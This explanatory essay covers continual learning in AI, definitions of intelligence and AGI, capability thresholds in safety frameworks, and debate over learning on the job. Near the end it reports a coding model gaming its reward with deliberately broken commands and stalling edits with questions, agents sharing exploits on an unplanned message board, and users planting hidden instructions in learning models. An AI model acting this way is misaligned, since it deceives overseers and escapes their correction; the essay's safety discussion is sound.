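# Human-like learning in AI and the capability thresholds that signal catastrophic risk

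## What human-level learning and capability thresholds mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce language, computer code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. People learn new work from little data and keep improving on the job. Some AI developers want systems that do the same, an ability usually called "human-like learning". A system has "human-level" intelligence, by contrast, if it does as well as people over some range of tasks, however it acquired the skill.

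A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a stated response when a model reaches it, such as stronger security or a delayed release. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in September 2023 to get some warning before an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. The companies disagree with one another and with their critics about which abilities to watch. Part of the disagreement comes from an older one about what intelligence is and whether it includes learning. Part of it also arises because today's models do most of their learning before anyone outside the company uses them.

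### Training, testing and release

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a passage, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights again using smaller and more selective data: sample answers written by people, ratings of the model's own answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

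Then the developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a poorly prompted model looks weaker than it is. The developer usually releases the model with a system card, a report on the model's test results, abilities and safeguards.

From that point the weights normally stay as they are. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the large amounts of data and computing power needed to change them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback of changing them as loss of certification. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who have tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, these records describe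 a model that is no longer in use.

A model can adapt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. It computes each word from its weights and the text it is given, so new text changes the output. For example, if a user pastes in five invoices with the right account code beside each, the model will often code a sixth in the same way. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the text.

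Software around a model can extend its learning across sessions by saving notes from one session and putting the relevant parts into the model's input in a later one. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) tested this with two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. An ordinary agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps by itself) starts from zero even when it gets a difficult request that it has resolved before. The company's software turned each episode into short, plain-language rules, based on either verdicts of success and failure or people's corrections. Agents with and without this memory did equally well on the first trial. After that, the success rate of the agents with memory rose as the store filled, while the rate of the others stayed flat. The company's business is memory for AI agents, so it had an interest in the result, but the comparison was reasonable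 because the control agents could also look things up, though in a store that never changed.

The remaining route is further training, in which the developer gathers new data, changes the weights and repeats the tests before releasing a new version. Some researchers want the model to do this by itself. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that adjusts its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes the difficulty as finding which of 27 billion numbers to change. The team had the model repair an error in a broken version of itself, and larger models made better repairs. This shows that a model can direct changes to its own weights, although repairing a planted error is a much smaller task than absorbing months of experience.

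Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, without the loss of earlier skills. The model can learn by updating its weights or by storing notes, and the difference matters because only updating changes the weights that were tested.

A new bookkeeper learns while working, with no separate training phase. In the first week, a colleague explains how the firm treats travel costs, and one explanation is generally enough. By the third month, the bookkeeper knows which supplier tends to bill twice, no longer asks about the month-end routine, and has picked up a good deal that nobody set out to teach. These lessons last, do little harm to earlier knowledge, and carry over to cases that no colleague mentioned. The bookkeeper's learning has high sample efficiency, meaning that it takes little data or practice to reach a given skill. A language model may start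 with more accounting knowledge than the bookkeeper will ever have, but without notes or retraining, it does not improve over a hundred days of work.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), observes that many current systems learn only during training or in context, but that robust behaviour requires them to learn and retain new skills over time. The paper also separates learning from memory. A system that takes in a new fact but loses it a week later has a memory problem, as does a model that follows a correction perfectly until the conversation ends.

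### Definitions of intelligence

Whether the bookkeeper or the model is more intelligent depends on which of the main definitions of intelligence we use. Several of these define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for a machine with something like the breadth of a human mind.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

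$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that chooses the next action based on the whole history so far. An environment, $\mu$, is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, and it returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. The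 agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments in $E$.

Learning affects the agent's reward because the agent does not know which environment it is in and has to find out which actions are rewarded. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 before it discovers how to get 1.0. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The same tension between early and eventual success underlies a question they take from psychologists, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that intelligence shows in the speed of adapting and learning, since solving a hard problem at once depends on experience, and solving it eventually may only require trying everything.

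Nobody can calculate the number exactly, however, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. $K$ can only be approximated, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. The choice of weighting matters because a different one could reverse the ranking of the same two agents.

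*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns limited experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Chollet argues that skill is only a product of intelligence and a poor measure of it, because a developer can also produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. By Chollet's definition, if two systems have the same prior knowledge and the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

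The measure also has to allow for how far the test departs from the practice. Chollet calls this generalization difficulty and defines it as

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

where $H$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, the same quantity as Legg and Hutter's $K$. $\text{Sol}$ is the shortest program that performs well enough in the test, and $\text{TrainSol}$ is the shortest one that performs perfectly in practice. The top line therefore counts how much extra programming it takes to turn the practice solution into one that passes. If the practice solution already passes, the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is close to 1, and a system that succeeds anyway has shown something.

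Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen snapshot of its ability at a task. For example, a training algorithm for games is part of the learning system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. A released language model has fixed weights, so it looks more like a skill program than a learner. The analogy is loose because in-context learning lets the model pick up some new tasks after release, but it explains why people who accept Chollet's definition are unimpressed by high scores on familiar tasks.

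Chollet explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who want one scale for every possible mind. He holds that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that human minds are specialists too. For example, people easily find short routes on a flat map, do worse in three dimensions and are effectively helpless in four. He would therefore compare machines with people, on tasks that assume only what people know from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers add up. The ARC puzzles apply this idea, and the series now includes ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines two recent models in these environments.

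OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The definition does not mention learning or depend on how a system came to do the work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of leaving out mechanism, but object that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once somebody puts it to use, which law or custom may prevent. OpenAI still describes its mission as making sure that AGI benefits humanity, but *Our principles*, the statement Altman (2026) published for the company, does not define the term.

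Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the "expert" and "virtuoso" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each system is also classed as narrow or general. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as emerging and general. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance.

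Morris and colleagues' grid does not specify how many tasks a system must pass, or whether any of them, including learning, is required. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid's choice between narrow and general as too coarse and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the 2025 update to Morris and colleagues' paper still rated the best systems as "emerging", a judgement that predates the models of 2026.

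The most detailed scoring comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. On their definition, a system counts as an AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at them. They borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. A system with 100% is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

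| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

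The total score doubled in two years, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero for both models. This is the ability to retain new information from recent experience. The test items are ordinary office requests, such as formatting a balance sheet to the standard that came up earlier in the week or recalling what yesterday's conversation with a colleague was about. Hendrycks and colleagues call the condition "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a small part of the reasoning score that tests whether a system can infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models are now well behind the best, and the project's website gives scores only for these two, so the zero for memory storage is a 2025 result that may not hold for newer models.

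The memory score also depends on the scoring method. Developers get round the missing memory with very long contexts and search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for these "capability contortions", which use a great deal of computing and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this makes a model more intelligent whenever somebody improves the software around it, and that a history test stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. An agent with a good store of notes might therefore score well on storage under Burnell's method and zero under Hendrycks's.

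A separate problem is that adding up the ten scores can hide a severe weakness in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs the whole, and it tries several averages, some of which give weak abilities more weight. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which turns GPT-5's 57% into zero.

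Even the meaning of "human-level" varies between definitions. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten abilities, a higher bar than a college degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that standard as the most precise part of their definition, but notes that they leave unclear whether a system only has to perform when prompted.

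### Two imagined systems

Suppose a company builds a "frozen expert" that does every existing job as well as the best human practitioner but learns nothing after release, even within a single conversation. A rival builds a "quick novice" that knows about as much as a ten-year-old but can master an unfamiliar job in a few weeks and keep what it has learned.

Under OpenAI's charter, the frozen expert is an AGI, at least until the jobs change, and the quick novice is far from being one. Chollet's measure ranks the novice higher because it rewards learning new skills quickly, whereas the expert got its skill from training data and gains no more. Legg and Hutter's measure would probably also favor the novice. It sums an agent's rewards over every environment that a computer can simulate. Human jobs are a tiny part of these, and in the rest an agent that cannot learn earns reward only by luck.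 The novice's score doesn't depend on whether it learns by changing its weights or by reading notes, because Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule for choosing actions that can draw on its whole history.

The results are less clear under the other two definitions. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, the frozen expert performs at virtuoso level or above on most tasks but fails one that they call essential to generality, so its rating depends on the question they left open. The novice would start near the bottom, though they note that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress to the next level. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the expert could reach 89%, losing ten points for memory storage and one for adaptation. The novice might lose most of the thirty points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics and score around 70%, below the expert, even though the expert cannot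 form lasting memories.

Any dangerous abilities the frozen expert has are present when it is released, so a good enough test will detect them. The quick novice could pass the same test because it doesn't yet have those abilities, then acquire them a month later.

### The parts of a capability threshold

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and finds capability thresholds in nine. To set a threshold, a developer begins with a threat model, a plausible way the AI system could lead to serious harm, and asks what abilities the system would need for that to happen. Google DeepMind, for example, defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of such abilities.

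A complete threshold has four parts: an ability, a level, a test and a response. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one of the abilities is helping people with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats. The level, which OpenAI calls High, is "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. This measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Tests for such an ability include expert-written questions and trials in which novices attempt related work with and without a model. In response, OpenAI must have security controls in place during the model's development and safeguards in place before its release. A higher level, Critical, requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

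The test is usually the weakest of the four parts. No company can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes and judge how well the results apply to the real task. The level also tends to be described in words rather than numbers. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing, whereas xAI and the coding company Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores. A score is easier to check, but it may reflect performance on the benchmark more than the danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

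Two other kinds of limit resemble capability thresholds. A compute threshold limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers use that number as a stand-in for ability because a developer can count it before testing the model. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm after safeguards, so two equally able models can fall on opposite sides of it if one has better safeguards.

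The frameworks focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI. Some add manipulation, self-replication or loss of control. None of the twelve lists of threat models in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the ability to learn quickly, or to keep learning after release, as a danger in its own right.

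### Catastrophic risk and the rival warning signs

"Catastrophic" covers harm on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents and crimes, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, the collapse of power grids or financial systems, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Human extinction is the most extreme case. California's Senate Bill 53 and other laws have their own definitions. Unfair decisions, lost jobs and excessive trust in chatbots can be serious but generally fall outside the term, although a few companies' frameworks also cover discrimination. "Risk" refers to the possibility of harm, so a catastrophic risk can be unlikely.

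An AI could cause a catastrophe of this sort without being human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including a "Pandemic AI" that can engineer and produce new pathogens, a "Cyberwarfare AI", and a "Recursive AI" that runs the whole cycle of AI research without people. The frozen expert might be any of these and still fall short of their definition of AGI.

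There are five main answers to which sign should count as the warning. One is learning ability itself, because a mind that can learn every job, as the researcher Ilya Sutskever has described, could learn the dangerous ones too. Most companies with thresholds look first to weapons and cyber abilities, where the path from a model to mass harm is shortest and easiest to describe. Others consider automated AI research the most important sign, because a system that improves its successors could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone had planned for. Some laws use training compute, which regulators can count in advance, although it isn't a definite measure of what a model can do. The last group holds that no measure of ability is enough alone, because the danger also depends on what a system tends to do, who has access to it and how well the safeguards work.

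## The view that learning on the job is the decisive step

The case for treating learning ability itself as the warning sign comes mainly from Ilya Sutskever and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, has described the kind of learner he wants to build. Patel argues that such a learner could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, just by learning on the job. They discussed both ideas in a November 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025).

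Sutskever claimed that a human is not an AGI, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to fill the gaps. He pictured a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel contrasted this with the older idea of a system that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can learn to do every job.

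### From one learner to every skill

The argument starts from the premise that an AI can learn as well as a person. Sutskever thinks this is possible because people learn mathematics and programming well, even though evolution had no time to prepare us for them as it may have for seeing and moving. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could also have. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, partly because the teenager can tell how the driving is going without being told by a teacher. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else. He acknowledges that neurons may do more computation than we think, which could be an obstacle to machines learning as well as people.

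A company that owns a human-like learner can then run as many copies as its computers allow and give each one a different job. Patel expects employers to take on these copies faster than they hire people. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that a copy could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas every copy is as good as the one the firm has already vetted.

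The copies then pool what they have learned, which people can do only by slow teaching. Patel made this point in his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. His December essay adds a possible mechanism from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents would do different jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it in batches.

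If all of this works, one system ends up with the skills of every job in the economy. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It doesn't require anyone to invent a better algorithm or the AI to redesign itself. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as well as a person does. Sutskever estimated that a human-like learner was 5 to 20 years away.

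Sutskever accepts less of the argument than Patel does. He expects such learners to produce very rapid economic growth. But when Patel suggested that one company could put a copy in every job and get far ahead of everyone else, Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

### Whether notes are enough

Patel doubts that today's models meet the first premise, and he compares teaching them to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's comparison, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next student, who has never played. Patel argues that no notes would let that student play well at the first attempt, and that notes are all a user can give a language model. After spending perhaps a hundred hours building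 tools to rewrite transcripts and find clips for his podcast, he rated the models 5 out of 10. They improved during a session as he corrected them, but lost the improvement when it ended.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He compared the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into an airliner. Hardly anyone has yet given a model all the records of their job. Lambert's whole newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by one model's estimate, which would fit into an existing model's input, but he had never tried it. He expected that longer inputs and better retrieval of past work would make systems look just like continual learners, and that something that feels like rapid adaptation would arrive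 in 2027.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the saxophone example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that the notes can run to millions of tokens, the student can write programs, and the teacher can send in the same student in the same mental state as often as necessary. Patel had complained that a coding assistant undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests trying a code comment that gives the reason, as programmers do. He also thinks the comparison understates how much training people need. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and few companies invest anything like that in fitting a model to one job.

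Patel repeated the saxophone argument in August 2026, and Steven Byrnes gives a more technical version in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Suppose developers train a model to imitate a learner and then freeze its weights. The model must then reproduce, through temporary calculations, what the real learner did by changing its own weights over millions of steps. Byrnes considers that impossible. A reader objected that the model can also write notes to itself, such as where to look first when a similar bug turns up.

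They may both be right, about different skills. A written note can convey a tip about a bug but not the feel of a saxophone reed. Much office work lies between the two, and notes have been getting more useful for it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how earlier models brought up stored notes where they didn't belong. In its author's experience, Kimi K2.5 still does this, while Claude ignores irrelevant notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) recommends studying notes and weight changes together, because reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever led to a good score) can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

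The danger may not depend much on who is right in this dispute. Text is far easier to share than weights. *Learning on the Job*, the experiment with rule-writing software, found that lessons stored by each of its two models also helped the other. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) extends the idea to many agents by having a language model decide, before each task, which group's past experience the agent should receive. If Lambert and Mowshowitz are right, pooling lessons becomes easier and could come sooner. Their replies count against another part of Patel's view, that a major breakthrough still has to happen first.

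### Whether fine-tuning could replace it

A company could also make some progress with repeated fine-tuning. A legal software business might adapt a general model to the law, a large firm might adapt that version to its own files, and a department might adapt it again. Patel responds with a story about a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable precisely when nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their work. Other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and the biologist has many other tasks to do the same day.

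In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. He thinks people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each case, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He suspects that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody has yet turned it into a convenient product.

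The coding company Cursor already runs a narrow version of the whole cycle, described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026). The company collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with its Composer model, turns their reactions into scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it. One round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

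These figures come from Cursor itself, and the gains are small. Cursor's staff also decide what counts as a good outcome, whereas a new employee largely works that out alone. Still, the system pools lessons from many users into one set of weights several times a day, so that part of the argument no longer depends on a future invention. Cursor hasn't shown that the method works in jobs where success is harder to score than in programming.

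### What a thousand copies would add

Copying could let an AI system gain experience in far more jobs than a person can. Suppose a company puts 1,000 copies of a model into 1,000 different jobs for six months, and each copy learns as fast as a capable new employee. Together they gain 500 person-years of experience, about as much as a dozen people get in their whole careers. If the company merges the lessons perfectly, it has one system with six months' experience in each of 1,000 jobs, a breadth that no living person has. But the system would still do each job like a useful newcomer rather than a veteran, unless lessons from one job also help in others.

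Now put all 1,000 copies into the same job. Assume, again only for illustration, that errors fall as the number of copies to the power −0.3. Then

$$\frac{\text{errors with 1,000 copies}}{\text{errors with 1 copy}} = 1000^{-0.3} \approx 0.126$$

The pooled system makes about an eighth as many errors as a single copy would after the same six months. That improvement is large but far less than thousandfold, and halving the errors again would take roughly ten times as many copies.

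Patel expects diminishing returns as more AI consultants learn on the job. The first thousand would each learn a great deal, he writes, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law, though nobody has published the exponent. Sutskever would also expect diminishing returns from copies of himself, because research benefits more from people who think differently. AI systems may gain some of that variety through experience, since Patel predicts that they will become less alike once they learn from different work.

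Computing power could also limit the copies. In a comment on the June essay, Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, when the largest training runs were heading for 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A machine that learned as efficiently as the best people, with as little computation as a brain, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once on existing hardware. Greenblatt infers that machine learners will either need more examples than people or use much more computation on each one. If they need more computation per example, the explosion might not be so rapid.

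### Merging what the copies have learned

When the lessons are in the weights, merging is harder than copying a file. Two copies start out identical, take different jobs, and end up with different numbers in the same places. The simplest method takes each copy's change from the starting weights and adds the average change to the original:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

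Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $v_i$ is the change that copy $i$ made to them, and $k$ is the number of copies. The formula multiplies each copy's change by $1/k$, so with 1,000 copies, something that only one of them learned is added at a thousandth of its strength and may have almost no effect.

The largest test of such methods comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and programming, using base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, and combined them into 10,866 merged models. The average prediction error, $L$, followed a simple rule:

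$$L = L_{\infty} + \frac{A}{k+b}$$

$L_{\infty}$ is the error that would remain no matter how many specialists were merged, $A$ sets how much error merging can remove, and $b$ is a small correction. Averaging helps because the specialists' peculiarities partly cancel out. If $b$ is zero, going from one specialist to five gives 80% of the improvement that an unlimited number would give, and in the experiments most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists. Larger models had a lower $L_{\infty}$ and needed fewer specialists to get near it.

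This gives Patel's view some support, since the merged models performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all nine fields and used a tiny fraction of the compute. But the rule also implies that the hundredth specialist adds almost nothing. Nine academic subjects are also an easier test than a thousand jobs, where a procedure that is correct at one firm may be wrong at another.

Long experience may make merging even harder. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares specialist models at different stages of training. In its language experiments, the specialists' accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% after 256 training steps to 81.9% after 2,048, while the merged models got worse by at least 2.4% under every method. Image models showed the same pattern. This is a problem for an argument in which each copy spends months learning one job before the merger.

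*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Before the models are merged, each specialist gets an extra round of training to keep its own answers on its own tasks and match the original model's answers on the other specialists' tasks. The best versions of this method beat the strongest earlier methods in all the main experiments, on both image and language models. The extra training needs sample inputs from the other tasks, but not the correct answers.

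A company can also avoid averaging by training one central model on the records of all the copies' work, as Cursor does and Millidge's hive mind would. Merging then becomes ordinary training, with ordinary costs, and the company needs its customers' permission to use the records. Patel concedes that pooling many separate versions may be harder than updating one customer's version. He expects developers to solve this in time but doesn't say how.

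### How fast the world would supply the lessons

Sutskever thinks adoption could slow things down because the world is big, parts of it move at different speeds, and some countries will have stricter rules than others. Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for the modest use of AI so far, calling it "cope". Borrowing a point from Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and that a real human-like learner would fit in faster. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, some ten thousand times AI companies' revenue in December 2025. Patel attributed the gap to what the models could not do.

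That is a fair argument about why firms weren't buying, but it doesn't settle how fast an AI could learn from the work itself. However quickly a copy reads, if it negotiates a five-year contract, it will find out over five years whether the contract was good.

Learning on the job is central to Reed's argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps of the work. Programming is the major exception, because the code is the work. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, meaning there is no public archive of how start-ups raise their next round of money. Better sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data does not exist. Simulation can't supply that data either, since customers reveal what they want only by choosing. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence would have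 to come from slow and expensive practice in the real economy.

Reed agrees with Patel that deployment is important and gives reasons to expect the process to be gradual and visible. Reed admits to making "bombastic claims" and to some guesswork about what data the companies hold. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster progress. In reply to Patel's June essay, he gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI that speeds up AI research to find the missing method. Reed answers that researchers confined to a data centre, whether human or artificial, couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without real problems to try it on.

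### Competition when use improves the model

Patel's forecast of the commercial effects changed within a year. In December 2025 he expected that no company would pull far ahead. One would release a crude early version of continual learning, and rivals would use it, work out how it was done, and catch up, as they had before. Reaching human-level learning on the job might then take another 5 to 10 years of improvements.

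By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expected the leading developers to pull further ahead as people used their models. The best model would attract more people with harder work, and their feedback would improve it, which would attract more of them. Customers would find it hard to leave, because changing models would be like firing an employee who had spent months learning about the firm and training a replacement from scratch. Developers might subsidise companies that let a model learn from their sessions, and withhold their best models from companies that refuse.

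The two forecasts are compatible if rivals can copy the method but not the accumulated experience. Sutskever also expects experience to be hard to copy, but he draws a different conclusion, that many specialists will compete. He expects one company to have spent heavily to become very good at litigation and another to have done the same in some other complicated trade, and neither will want to repeat the other's training. Patel objected that this requires several companies to reach human-like learning at about the same time, and Sutskever offered only his intuition in reply.

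The August prediction that matters most for safety is that developers will release models earlier. Patel says that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. A delay like that gives a developer time for tests and safeguards. If models learned mainly from use, the developer would also miss four months of lessons while a rival's worse model, already in use, kept learning. A cautious developer would then lose some of its model's future ability as well as some sales.

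### Why its holders think the ability is dangerous

Patel told Sutskever that a machine that learns like a person and can merge its copies would leave the world in "a very precarious situation". A new employee becomes productive in about six months, and this system would improve at that rate in every job at once. Sutskever replied that "the whole problem is the power". Even a sensible goal could lead to results we dislike if a strong enough system pursued it single-mindedly.

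His main response is gradual release, which he had come to value more over the previous year because people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine a powerful system until they see one. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safe largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. The difficulty is that a system that learns on the job also gains abilities during its gradual release. Engineers learn from an aircraft crash, but the other aircraft don't gain new abilities from each flight.

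Pooling spreads bad lessons as efficiently as good ones. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, because Jackson and colleagues discarded such cases and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor's staff noticed both behaviours and changed the scoring. They argue that real users expose this kind of cheating faster than a simulation does. That works if users can see the harm. *Routed Continual Learning* cites a more worrying case, in which separately started agents created an unplanned shared message board and used it to pass on exploits.

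Some people would also teach a model bad lessons on purpose. Patel asks how a developer could stop a user from planting a hidden instruction or a malicious tendency in a model that learns from everyone. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that even well-meaning users, with enough updates, would probably make a model forget its initial training, including whatever it had learned about refusing dangerous requests. Patel and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* both point out that nearly all current safety methods assume frozen weights, so Patel would replace the single check before release with regular inspections.

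Sutskever also raises the more hopeful possibility that a system able to generalize as reliably as a person might learn human values better than today's models do, because learning what people value requires generalizing from limited experience. He thinks the question can't be answered yet.

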